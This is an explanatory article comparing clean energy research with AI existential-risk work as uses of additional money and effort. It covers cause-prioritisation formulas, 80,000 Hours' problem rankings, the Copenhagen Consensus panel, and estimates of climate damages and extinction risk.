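# Clean energy research compared with AI existential risk as a use of additional money and work

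## What is being compared, and how causes are ranked

Cause prioritisation is the study of which problems most deserve additional money or work. One recurring comparison is between clean energy research and work on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI). Clean energy research here means research, development and first demonstration of low-carbon energy technologies. AI existential risk is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and AI safety work is the technical research, policy work and institution-building meant to lower that chance. The comparison matters to anyone who still has money or time to commit, such as a foundation choosing a new programme, a ministry with a research budget, or a physics graduate who could go into batteries or machine learning.

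### What a grant pays for

A grant for clean energy research might pay a university laboratory to build a lithium-air battery cell or look for a catalyst that makes hydrogen from water more cheaply. It might cover part of the cost of a first full-size plant that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Commercial lenders tend to avoid such plants because nobody has a record of running one. A grant might also pay salaries at a think tank that argues for larger public research budgets, in the hope that a small grant leads to a much larger amount of government funding.

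Engineers place technologies on a readiness scale that NASA developed in the 1970s. *The Economics of Climate Innovation* (Dugoua and Moscona, 2025) describes level 1 as an idea with its basic principles worked out, level 8 as a first-of-a-kind commercial plant under test, and level 9 as commercial operation. The International Energy Agency later added two levels for technologies that are spreading through the market. Clean energy research stops at around level 8. Deployment comes after that, and covers subsidies for installing solar panels, wind turbines and other equipment that already works.

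Clean energy research and deployment often share a budget heading, so they are easily confused. The American infrastructure and climate laws of 2021 and 2022 gave the Department of Energy $50.1 billion for deployment, $33.0 billion for demonstration and only $1.7 billion for research and development. Economists broadly agree that governments should pay for research. They are less sure about large deployment subsidies, which speed up adoption and let manufacturers learn by making things, but can also lock in today's designs and give money to firms that would have managed without it. Deployment also produces some new knowledge, since a factory that doubles its output usually finds ways to cut costs. Even so, total "clean energy spending" is a poor guide to how much money and work already goes to research.

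A grant for AI safety work pays mostly for people and, if the project is technical, computing time. A researcher might study how to tell whether an AI system behaves well only because it has detected a test. A policy group might draft rules on what a developer must check before releasing a system, and a training programme might bring newcomers into the field. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists dangers that include humans losing control of autonomous systems and dictators or others using AI to concentrate power. The field has no standard counterpart to the readiness scale, because its members do not agree on what a finished solution would look like.

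### Why private firms underinvest in both

A firm that finds a better catalyst pays the whole cost of the search but keeps only part of the benefit. Others can use the same idea without using it up, and the patent that protects the catalyst also publishes how it works, which helps competitors design around it. Economists call the benefit to others a knowledge spillover. Because of it, private firms do less research than would be best for everyone. Dugoua and Moscona report an estimate by Myers and Lanahan, who studied small firms with research grants from the US Department of Energy and found that each patent by such a firm led to about three more by others.

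The same is largely true of AI safety work. A developer that publishes a good test for deception in AI systems gives it to its rivals for free. If it keeps the test secret, the danger remains in its rivals' systems.

The other failure is that companies bear only part of the harm they cause. The owner of a coal plant does not pay for the warming or dirty air it causes, so coal power sells for less than it costs society. That shrinks the market a clean competitor can expect, and investors who foresee a small market will not fund the early research. In AI, a developer that releases a dangerous system bears only the share of the harm that falls on its own staff and shareholders. Most of the people who would lose from extinction are not yet born and cannot buy anything or vote.

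A government can correct part of the energy market's failure by taxing each tonne of carbon. Extinction risk from AI is harder to tax because nobody can measure it directly, and no court could award damages after an extinction.

Firms still do some of the work in both fields, because they can sell cheap power and AI systems that follow instructions. The argument from market failure shows that they do too little in each field, but not which field would make better use of additional money and work.

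### Marginal and average value

If a field has spent $1 billion and produced $20 billion of benefit, its average value is $20 of benefit per dollar. Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, given what others already spend. It can be far lower than the average, since earlier funders will have picked the best projects. Mass immunisation of children has an excellent average value. Governments and large foundations know this and pay for it on a huge scale, so a new donor may find little left to do.

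The average is also misleading for research. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, points out that it would be the right figure only if research left undone today could never be done later. Usually someone else would eventually do the research, so extra money produces the result sooner. Getting a better solar cell three years sooner is worth three years of cheaper power. Getting an AI safety technique sooner could be worth a great deal if it means the technique is ready before the system that needs it, and very little if it would have been ready in time anyway.

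The bigger problem may therefore not be the best use of the next million. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by Coefficient Giving (a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025), compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths but receives roughly 100 times as much research money, or about twelve times as much per death. The next million will therefore do more against tuberculosis, unless a given proportional increase in funding achieves far more against cancer.

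If a funder spends enough on the best cause, additional money there stops doing more good than money spent elsewhere. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, imagines a grantmaker choosing between malaria treatment in Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States. The grantmaker starts with malaria, where protecting a child for a season costs about $5 to $6.50, and continues until the last dollar there saves no more lives than a dollar spent on cancer would. After that it funds both. So a claim that AI safety work beats clean energy research, or the reverse, applies to a particular level of spending and can stop being true as spending changes.

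### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Nobody can look up the marginal value of a dollar of AI safety work. The usual way round this is to split it into pieces that are easier to estimate. Coefficient Giving devised the approach, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a product of three ratios:

- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
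- Solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Scale measures how much good a full solution would do. Solvability, which many writers call tractability, is the share of the problem that a given proportional rise in resources would solve. Neglectedness is high when few resources already go to the problem, because an extra dollar is then a larger fraction of the total. For example, $1 million adds 1 per cent to a field that spends $100 million, but 0.01 per cent to one that spends $10 billion. Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar, or marginal value, because the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources cancel out.

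The cancellation works only if "the problem" means the same thing in every ratio. If someone takes the whole harm of climate change as the scale but counts only research budgets as the resources, clean energy research will look both enormous and neglected. The result will be far too high unless the solvability figure allows for everything else that affects emissions, from carbon taxes to turbine makers' private spending. The same goes for AI, where developers do a good deal of ordinary reliability work that may or may not lower existential risk. 80,000 Hours counts only effort aimed directly at a problem and lowers solvability where others are already making progress indirectly. It also warns that a narrow problem tends to rank above a broad one, so "malaria" will look better than "global health". By the same logic, a hand-picked branch of AI safety will look better than "energy".

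A small budget is also weak evidence on its own. Others may have left a problem alone because they do not value what is at stake, which leaves an opportunity for a donor who does. They may also have looked and found nothing useful to do.

Where good data on results exist, one can compare the results directly, without the three ratios. Oehlsen treats the ratios as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness in areas where a direct estimate is too hard or too prone to error. Two such areas, original research and political advocacy, make up most of the work funded in both causes. All factors in the exact formula carry equal weight, since a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. Coefficient Giving nevertheless says that it has come to rely more on importance (its word for scale) and less on tractability, which seems reasonable if guesses about tractability are mostly noise.

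### The logarithmic case

To get numbers out of the formula one has to assume something about how returns fall as spending grows. The common assumption is that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem, which makes the share solved a logarithmic function of annual spending R:

share solved = k × ln R + a constant

The slope of that curve is k ÷ R, so one extra dollar solves k ÷ R of the problem. Multiplying by scale S gives

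marginal value = S × k ÷ R

or scale times solvability divided by current spending. Here k is solvability for small increases: 1 per cent more money solves k per cent of the problem. (A full doubling solves about 0.69k, a conversion to watch for, since 80,000 Hours states solvability per doubling.)

Suppose solving problem A would be worth $10 trillion and the world spends $20 billion a year on it, while solving problem B would be worth $1 trillion and the world spends $100 million a year on it. Suppose also that solvability, k, is 0.1 for both. The next dollar does $50 of good on A ($10 trillion × 0.1 ÷ $20 billion) and $1,000 of good on B, though B is a tenth of the size. The next dollar would do equal good on both if B's solvability were 0.005, or if funders raised spending on B to $2 billion a year. In the second case, the extra $1.9 billion would have solved about 30 per cent of problem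 B, doing an average of roughly $158 of good per dollar, about three times as much as the last dollar spent.

Cotton-Barratt reached nearly the same formula from a different starting point. He considered a single research problem of unknown difficulty, where the chance that one more dollar brings the solution is inversely proportional to total spending so far. His rough estimate for nuclear fusion assumes $5 billion of annual spending, $1,000 billion of annual benefit from success, and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time the world has put in 100 times the resources it has so far. The annual benefit divided by annual spending is 200. Multiplying this by 0.5 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 100 (about 4.6) gives a return of about $22 per dollar. He offers the inputs only as illustrations.

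The guess about difficulty has surprisingly little effect on the result. If an even chance of success took 10,000 times the resources instead of 100 times, the answer would fall only by half, to about $11. The probability of ever succeeding matters much more, because cutting it tenfold cuts the value tenfold. Someone who thinks that making advanced AI safe is close to impossible, or that today's researchers have no way to begin, can therefore accept the formula and still put the value of the work near zero.

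The assumption of logarithmic returns fits drug research in the United States, where new approvals have risen roughly in a straight line while spending grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and near its end, where they may be lower. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic growth in the number of first-rate contributors to mature fields and square-root growth in young ones, though a count of contributors is a crude measure of progress. The difference could matter for AI safety, which is the younger field. Doubling spending halves the value of the next dollar under logarithmic returns but reduces it by only about 29 per cent under square-root returns. The rule also does not describe single projects, such as a demonstration plant, which generates no electricity if it is only half built.

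### Putting the benefits in one unit

The scale of both causes has to be measured in the same unit, which is done mostly with conversion rates such as the social cost of carbon and the discount rate. The social cost of carbon is the estimated money value of all the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If it were $100, a project that averted a tonne for every $20 spent would produce $5 of benefit per dollar. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less than present ones. At 3 per cent, $100 of benefit fifty years from now counts as about $23 today.

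Moral weight is how much one being's welfare counts against another's. Oehlsen reports that Open Philanthropy values a lost year of life equally anywhere in the world, which gives rich and poor people equal weight. The weight of future people matters more for AI. 80,000 Hours compares a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1 per cent worse if only people alive now count, but vastly worse if future generations count too.

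### What kinds of evidence exist

Clean energy research has a record of measured outcomes. Researchers can count the patents and sales of firms that won grants. Dugoua and Moscona cite work by Howell that found the Department of Energy's small-business grants greatly increased both, especially among firms short of finance. Analysts also have years of price data for solar panels and batteries. Estimating how much carbon dioxide a patent averts, and how much harm that prevents, still requires models.

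AI safety researchers can measure whether a technique catches a flaw in a present-day system. But the catastrophe they aim to prevent has never happened, and decades without one would look the same whether their work had averted it or the danger had never been real. Estimates of the work's value therefore rest on surveys of experts, philosophical argument, forecasts of AI progress, and calculations based on these.

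## Rankings by expert judgement

80,000 Hours has ranked AI among the world's most pressing problems since 2016. Over the same ten years, climate change has fallen to ninth and last place on the organization's main list. Clean energy research has never had its own place. In *Best problems to work on?*, which charted the early scores, the researcher Anders Sandberg noted that "cheap green energy" was only on a list of further candidates without scores. Anyone using the list for this comparison therefore has to rely on the rank of climate change, which is a rather poor substitute for a rank of energy research.

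### The 2016 scores and a challenge to them

In its early rankings, 80,000 Hours scored each problem by adding up to 16 points for scale, up to 12 for neglectedness and up to 8 for solvability. It graded solvability loosely at first. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* describes a revision that tied the solvability points to the share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve. A score of 4 meant about 1 per cent and a 6 meant 10 per cent. Every two points stood for a factor of ten, so adding the points was equivalent to multiplying the three ratios in the formula for marginal value.

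According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours concluded in 2016 that AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than health in poor countries, its lowest-rated area. A thousandfold gap equals six points in the scoring.

80,000 Hours' first climate profile, announced in *New report*, dealt only with extreme warming. It gave climate change 4 out of 8 for solvability, because each country gains by leaving the work to others, and 2 out of 12 for neglectedness. A neglectedness score of 2 corresponds to about $10 billion of spending a year. The world was spending at least ten times as much, but 80,000 Hours discounted the total because it judged that much of the money would have been spent anyway, did not address the extreme risks or went to poor projects.

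In *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile*, Martin Hare Robertson (2019) proposed a total score of 24 for climate change, which would have made it a "recommended" cause. He gave it 14 for scale, raised its neglectedness score from 2 to 4 and raised its solvability score from 4 to 6.

Hare Robertson bases his case on solvability on a rough calculation. Project Drawdown, a research group that catalogues ways to cut emissions, had listed 80 measures that would together avoid 1,034 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2050, at a cost of $29.6 trillion. If emissions stayed flat, they would total about 1,110 billion tonnes over those years, so the measures would avoid nearly all of them. Climate investment at the rate of the time would total $13.9 trillion over thirty years, and doubling it would add enough to pay for almost half the list. Hare Robertson concluded that doubling investment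 would solve between 10 and 100 per cent of the problem, and he used the bottom of that range. He admits that the calculation has many flaws. One is that it treats money as the only thing in short supply. A more basic limitation for clean energy research is that people can already install most of the measures on the list, so the calculation estimates the effect of more deployment rather than more research.

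On neglectedness, he argued that a cause can receive $10 billion a year and still be short of money if the full solution costs far more. The United Nations had just called for a three- to fivefold increase in effort to hold warming to 1.5°C. A commenter replied that this argument leaves cost out of a cost-effectiveness estimate. The reply seems right, since a large final bill does not make an extra dollar a larger fraction of current spending. If two points represent a factor of ten here too, a score of 4 implies that climate change receives about $1 billion a year. The view that returns have not yet started to fall belongs in the solvability score, which Hare Robertson had already raised.

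Even the full revision would probably have left climate change behind AI. Global health scored 21 points in 2019, according to another commenter. If AI was still six points higher, at about 27, a climate score of 24 would be halfway between the two. An extra dollar spent on climate change would then do about thirty times as much good as one spent on global health, and about a thirtieth as much as one spent on AI. A third commenter doubted that climate work could compete even with global health, given economists' existing cost-effectiveness estimates.

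### How climate change fell to ninth place

In 2022, 80,000 Hours published a new profile, *Climate change*, which gave verdicts in words instead of points. The organisation called work on climate change one of the best ways it knew of improving the long-term future, but less pressing than its highest priorities. It thought warming was far less likely than a pandemic to cause extinction directly. It expected the worst outcomes to come through wars and other disasters that warming makes more likely, and thought most readers would do more good by working on those. Climate change also rated poorly on neglectedness because it had received heavy funding for decades. For people who still chose to work on it, the organisation's suggestions included developing technology and advocating policies that cut emissions.

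The larger change came in October 2024, when 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* moved climate change out of the organisation's top group and into "other pressing problems", next to global health. Climate finance had nearly doubled since the figure in the 2022 profile. Stronger policy and cheaper technology had made warming above 4°C less likely, and the remaining warming seemed much less likely than AI, pandemics or nuclear war to kill everyone.

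The demotion is therefore partly a result of progress in clean energy. The price of lithium-ion batteries had fallen by 97 per cent in thirty years. Supporters of energy research would cite that progress as a reason to do more, whereas 80,000 Hours counts it as a reason to expect the next person to achieve less. That conclusion follows if earlier work used up the best opportunities, but it follows less clearly in research, where one advance can open the way to others.

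In the same update, 80,000 Hours conceded that climate change is probably easier to make progress on than at least some of its top problems. Everyone can see whether emissions are falling, which makes it easier to find out what works, while in AI safety it is much harder to tell whether anything has improved. It also noted that several countries cleaned up their electricity in the 1970s and 1980s by building nuclear plants quickly, that German subsidies for solar power helped cut the cost of modules by 92 per cent between 2000 and 2020, and that British emissions per person have fallen by a third since 2007. These are mainly cases of deployment or switching fuels, so they are better evidence that governments can cut emissions than that additional research money would help them do it.

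The gap in spending helps explain why the concession did not change the order. By a later estimate from 80,000 Hours, climate change receives about 500 times as much money as the prevention of engineered pandemics. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equal in scale, extra money does as much good in climate work only if doubling climate spending solves 500 times as large a share of the problem as doubling pandemic spending does. If doubling pandemic spending solved 1 per cent of its problem, doubling climate spending would have to solve 500 per cent of climate change, which is impossible. With a gap that large, climate work could match pandemic work only if climate change were the larger problem, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is smaller. The calculation does not apply to energy research, which receives only part of the climate money.

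The update also cites Johannes Ackva, a climate grantmaker, who told 80,000 Hours that the course of policy, technology and emissions could be largely set within ten to fifteen years, before people now starting their careers have done their best work. This is a reason for young people to choose another field, but it may be a reason for donors to give soon, since they can spend the money this year.

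80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains that the organisation reorganised the list around advanced AI in June 2025. It merged the separate groups of problems into one ranking and added, near the top, the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. It made these changes because artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can) might arrive by 2030. If it did, AI would affect most of the other problems on the list.

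Small Wars Journal (2026), an American publication on military affairs, printed the resulting order in January 2026:

1. AI systems that seek power
2. Extreme concentration of power
3. Engineered pandemics
4. Emerging challenges, such as the moral status of digital minds
5. Conflict between great powers
6. Factory farming
7. The suffering of wild animals
8. Global health
9. Climate change

80,000 Hours' own page had the same order in March, and its guide in August still put AI risks at the top and climate change well below them. Climate change ranks ninth, but the organisation considers everything on the list far more pressing than most of the work people do, and it wants climate change to receive more money than it does now. 80,000 Hours stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI in April 2025, and it warns that its views on them are unlikely to stay current. Climate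 change's ranking therefore reflects little of what has happened in energy since then.

### Who decides the order

The process is informal. Arden Koehler, who ran the organisation's website, described it in the discussion under *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a forum post written when climate change ranked fifth. She started from the previous list, surveyed staff and outside advisers, and made the final decision. The organisation had two research staff at the time. It says it looks for advisers who share its values, and it does not publish their answers. It had stopped using numerical scores because the estimates behind them did not drive its views and the scores made the ranking look more precise than it was.

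A list like this is evidence of what careful people conclude, given their values, after years of thinking about a question. It does not measure how much good a dollar does. Agreement from similar organisations does not add much support, because 80,000 Hours says that it draws mainly on people who work on effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), AI and existential risk, and it names Coefficient Giving as one of its sources.

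80,000 Hours acknowledges that its ranking depends heavily on its assumptions. If it dropped its views on AI, existential risk and future generations, and was also unwilling to back work with very uncertain results, factory farming and global health would move up. If it also gave no weight to animals, global health might come first. If it cared only about people alive now but still expected transformative AI by 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top.

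Climate change does not come first in any of these cases. The forum post suggested splitting the list into five, for near-term welfare, economic growth, catastrophic risk, extinction risk and better values. According to the post, animal welfare and global health were each more likely than climate change to lead one of the five. So longtermism is not the only reason climate change ranks low, though the ranking might differ if energy research were listed separately.

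### The Copenhagen Consensus panel

One group of experts did rank energy research as a separate item. In 2009 the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank run by the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, asked five economists how the world should spend up to $250 billion a year for ten years on climate change. The panel consisted of Jagdish Bhagwati, Nancy Stokey and three winners of the Nobel prize in economics, Finn Kydland, Thomas Schelling and Vernon Smith. They ranked energy research second out of fifteen proposals, behind research on spraying seawater to make clouds over the ocean reflect more sunlight. They ranked three global carbon taxes last, with the highest tax at the bottom.

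The panel worked from papers that estimated benefits and costs. Isabel Galiana and Christopher Green, economists at McGill University, calculated that spending $100 billion a year on energy research would avoid about $11 of climate damage for every dollar spent. In his paper on carbon taxes, Richard Tol estimated that the highest tax would cost more than its benefits were worth. The 11-to-1 ratio is an average for a very large programme, so it does not show how much good a small donor's next dollar would do. The contrast with taxes is also less sharp than the ranking suggests, because Galiana and Green wanted to pay for the research with a small carbon tax.

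AI was not on the list because the panel considered only responses to climate change. Later rounds compared problems of many kinds, and energy research did less well in them. In 2012 a panel with mostly the same members chose sixteen projects, largely in nutrition and disease. These included research on cooling the planet artificially but no energy research. Lomborg's 2023 selection of twelve investments for poorer countries has no energy research either. Neither selection includes AI safety work, so the Copenhagen rankings can support favouring energy research over carbon taxes but not over AI safety work.

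### Clean energy as a yardstick

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared clean energy with AI directly, though without numbers. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. In its first chapter he calls clean energy innovation "a baseline longtermist activity against which other potential actions can be compared", and adds that it sets a high bar.

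He gives five reasons. Replacing fossil fuels limits warming, and some of warming's effects will last many thousands of years. It also cleans the air. He puts deaths from fossil-fuel pollution at about 3.6 million a year, which he thinks is enough to justify rapid decarbonisation even without the climate benefits. Cheaper energy raises living standards in poor countries. Survivors of a collapse of civilisation could use the coal and oil left in the ground to rebuild industry. Finally, new energy technology makes a long period of stagnation less likely.

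Directly after the passage, MacAskill argues that governing the rise of AI, preventing engineered pandemics, moral change and averting stagnation are at least as important as clean energy innovation, and often far more neglected. He does not claim that clean energy innovation is the best thing a longtermist can do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours the same year, he named AI and pandemics as the main areas that longtermists work on. The passage therefore sets a standard that he expects good AI safety work to meet, but it gives no way to check whether a particular grant meets it.

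Clean energy makes a good baseline because its value does not depend on one disputed premise. Even a person who gives no weight to future generations benefits from cleaner air, whereas an AI safety grant loses most of its value if the danger was never real. AI safety could still be the better choice, because a small chance of an enormous benefit can be worth more on average than a modest benefit that is nearly certain. The difference matters more to a funder who wants to be fairly sure of having done some good. Even for that funder, the health benefits come from replacing fossil fuels, and a research grant can be credited only with those that arrive sooner because of it.

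### Objections to ranking whole causes

In *Effective Energy Altruism*, an undated and unfinished draft, Ackva, Laskowski and Defard object to using cause areas as the unit of comparison. They call these areas "arbitrary slicings of reality" and say that politics produced them. A donor who dismisses everything labelled "climate change" because it already attracts a lot of money may miss work that helps with several problems at once.

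Ackva and colleagues' own candidate is abundant clean energy. When they wrote, almost 3 billion people cooked with wood, dung or other biomass, about 1 billion had no electricity, and smoke from burning fuels killed over 6 million people a year. Building more coal plants would relieve energy poverty but worsen climate change and air pollution, while restricting energy use would ease those two problems but worsen energy poverty. Cheap clean energy helps with all three. Ackva and colleagues argue that it would still be worth having if they were wrong about the climate, either because existing technology was already on course to solve the problem or because it was too late to prevent much of the damage. They also consider energy innovation severely neglected relative to both the size of the task and other climate policies.

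80,000 Hours replies that nearly every cause has side benefits. For example, less conflict between great powers would make climate agreements easier, and less factory farming could lower the risk of a pandemic. The organisation accepts that green energy reduces air pollution, but thinks that working on a problem directly is usually better. By that reasoning, a donor who cares mostly about kitchen smoke might do more by paying for cleaner stoves than by funding a new reactor design. Ackva and colleagues answer that nobody can say how much each of the three problems matters compared with the others, and that this uncertainty favours solutions that address all three.

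In the old scoring system, two points represent a factor of ten. If energy poverty and air pollution are each as large a problem as climate change, counting all three triples the scale of clean energy, which adds about one point. Narrowing the cause from all climate work to research could matter more. If research hypothetically received a twentieth of the money, its neglectedness score would be about 2.6 points higher. But its solvability score would be lower, because doubling research alone solves less of the problem than doubling all climate work. The net effect could be positive or negative, so we can't infer the rank of energy research from the rank of climate change.

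The same objection applies to AI. The 2025 revision listed AI-enabled power grabs separately, and 80,000 Hours describes them as a new field with only a handful of people working in it. That is true of the new category, but for AI risk as a whole the organisation says only that fewer than 10,000 people work on it.

Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, makes a different objection, which holds even if the causes are well defined and correctly ranked. Projects within each cause differ so much in how much good they do that a strong project in a lower-ranked cause can do more than a weak project in a higher-ranked one. Suppose a typical AI safety grant does ten times as much good as a typical energy grant, and that grants in both fields range from a tenth of the typical value to ten times it. The best energy grant then does as much good as a typical AI safety grant and ten times as much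 as the worst AI safety grant.

Differences this large are realistic, at least in health. The best treatments in a set that 80,000 Hours discusses were originally estimated to be about 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Later corrections lowered the top estimate but left a wide spread. No comparable data exist for AI safety grants.

In the same example, though, the best AI grant does ten times as much good as the best energy grant, so a funder who can identify the best work in both fields should still begin with the higher-ranked cause. Eyal's point matters most to people who cannot choose so freely. 80,000 Hours itself tells readers that they may have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better, which could outweigh a large difference between causes. A battery chemist with little talent for machine learning may well do more good by working on batteries, even if the list ranks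 the causes correctly.

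## Models and surveys of the harm at stake

Ranking the two causes requires an estimate of how much harm each problem could do. For climate change, researchers estimate warming from emissions, then damage from warming. For AI, they mostly survey people about the probability of an existential catastrophe.

### From emissions to warming

In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024. That difference is too small to tell whether emissions have peaked. The estimate comes from the United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, as reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). UNEP expects warming to reach 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 if current policies continue, 2.6°C if governments fully carry out their national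 pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that follows government policy, gave a similar figure in November 2026. It now expects 2.7°C of warming on current policies, up from its earlier estimate of 2.6°C, according to Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31*.

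These projections had been falling. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.8°C of warming under current policies, down from 3.1°C a year earlier, though a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the drop. In 2026 the projection for current policies did not fall again, and the one for national pledges rose. Daily Sabah reports that this was because the United States formally withdrew from the Paris Agreement and estimates of past emissions were revised upward.

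UNEP can roughly quantify the uncertainty in its projections. OKO.press' *ONZ*, a Polish report on the 2026 edition, gives the 2.6°C projection a probability of 66 per cent, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of more warming even if governments keep their pledges. Another Polish report, Geekweek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), puts the chance of more than 3.4°C at 10 per cent.

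The most useful number for a funder of energy research is the warming caused by each additional tonne of carbon dioxide. Five years of emissions at today's rate, or about 200 billion tonnes, raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, so a technology that kept 10 billion tonnes out of the air would lower the peak by about 0.005°C. The relationship is nearly linear, so this estimate hardly depends on how much everyone else emits. The damage done by a given amount of warming is much harder to estimate.

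### From warming to lost output

One of the two main ways economists estimate climate damage is with a bottom-up model, which adds up separate studies of harms such as crop losses, deaths and coastal flooding. *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) uses a four-part model of this kind and estimates a social cost of carbon of $185 per tonne. Deaths from heat account for $90 of that, crop losses for $84, and energy use and sea-level rise together for $11. The model leaves out conflict, migration and species loss, among other things, because the research on them was too limited to use.

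A top-down model estimates the economic harm from warming as a whole, rather than channel by channel. Economists use decades of records on national income and temperature to check whether economies do worse in unusually hot years. *Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) used this method and projected that unchecked warming would leave average world income in 2100 about 23 per cent lower than in a stable climate.

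DICE, the best-known economic model of climate change, gives far smaller losses than Burke and colleagues do. In its 2023 version, by Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus, 3°C of warming costs 3.1 per cent of world output. The greater warming that Burke and colleagues assumed explains little of the gap. Losses in DICE rise with the square of the temperature increase, so 4.3°C would cost only about 6 per cent.

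Much of the disagreement is about whether heat lowers the level of output or its growth. If a heatwave ruins one harvest and the next year is normal, income returns to its old path. If the heatwave also makes people invest less, the economy starts the next year from a lower base and the losses accumulate. Suppose income would grow by 2 per cent a year without warming, and warming cuts that to 1.7 per cent. After 75 years income is 20 per cent lower than it would have been, but still about three and a half times as high as at the start, because the loss is measured against a much richer future.

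The records are too short to settle how temperature affects GDP. In *The GDP-Temperature Relationship*, Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021) tested 800 plausible models of the effect. Many predicted the data equally well, including some in which temperature had no effect. The models in which heat affects the level of GDP centred on losses of 1 to 3 per cent by 2100. For the best models in which it affects GDP growth, the range of uncertainty ran from a loss of 84 per cent to a gain of 359 per cent.

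The highest recent estimates have drawn heavy criticism. *The Economic Commitment of Climate Change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) projected that past emissions and inertia in the economy had already committed the world to a 19 per cent loss of income by mid-century. Other economists then found that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, strongly influenced the results. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 per cent to 23 per cent. The three researchers retracted the paper in December 2025. Their corrected estimate for mid-century was 17 per cent, with a wider range of uncertainty.

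*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), by Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, uses the average temperature of the whole planet instead of each country's own weather, because global temperature better predicts storms and other extremes. In the first version of the paper, 1°C of warming cut world output by 12 per cent, and the social cost of carbon was $1,056 per tonne. But this method relies on a single global series of a few dozen years. El Niño, a natural cycle in the Pacific, also affects both temperature and harvests, which makes the effect of warming hard to isolate.

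Averting a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth $185 on one respectable estimate and nearly six times as much on another. Any dollar figure for the benefits of energy research is subject to that uncertainty.

### Deaths from heat and cold

In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), Daniel Bressler measured the harm from carbon emissions in deaths instead of dollars. He fitted a curve to published projections of how death rates change with temperature and added it to the climate-economy model DICE. On the model's baseline path, the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, and heat causes 83 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2100. On the path that is optimal in the model once these deaths are included, warming reaches 2.4°C and there are 9 million excess deaths. On the baseline path, one extra person dies for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, which is about what three and a half Americans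 emit in their lifetimes.

UNEP's estimate of 2.8°C under current policies falls between Bressler's two warming paths. Interpolating linearly between his results gives about 26 million deaths, while a curve that steepens as temperatures rise, as his does, gives about 17 million. These interpolations are crude, but they suggest that the often-quoted 83 million is several times too high for current policies. The figure of 4,434 tonnes per death also comes from the hotter path, so averting that many tonnes today probably saves less than one life.

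At the low end of Bressler's uncertainty range, warming saves lives because fewer people die of cold, and at the high end each tonne kills three times as many people as in his central estimate. He counts only the direct effect of temperature on death rates, leaving out floods, food shortages, infectious disease and war. He also stops counting in 2100, when much of today's carbon dioxide will still be in the air. But his count can also overstate the harm, because it treats the death of a frail person who would have lived a few more months like the death of a child.

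### Whether warming could cause extinction

Even 83 million deaths would be about 1 per cent of the people now alive. To see whether warming could kill everyone, 80,000 Hours considers a much worse case, in which humanity burns all the fossil fuel it could ever recover. The chance of more than 9°C of warming by 2100 would then be about one in six. One disputed study suggests that at very high concentrations of carbon dioxide, the clouds that shade large parts of the oceans could break up, which could bring total warming to about 13°C.

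With 13°C of warming, nobody could work outdoors in the tropics for most of the year, and crops would probably fail across India and regions with a similar climate, but much of the Earth's land would remain habitable. If all the polar ice melted, the sea would rise by around 80 metres and flood fifty major cities, but most land would stay above water and the melting would take centuries. Tokyo has already adapted to about four metres of relative sea-level rise, because the ground beneath it sank during the twentieth century. 80,000 Hours puts the risk that climate change directly causes human extinction below 1 in 1,000,000.

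The philosopher Toby Ord gives a much higher figure in *The Precipice* (2020), 1 in 1,000 over the next century, partly because he counts any existential catastrophe, including a collapse from which humanity never recovers. For AI he gives 1 in 10. In *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), a book-length review of the climate evidence, John Halstead gives a best guess of about 1 in 100,000 for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe, and he found it hard to make a case for more than 1 in 1,000. These numbers are all judgements by people who have read the science, not outputs of a climate model, so on extinction the evidence about climate change is more like the evidence about AI than it first appears.

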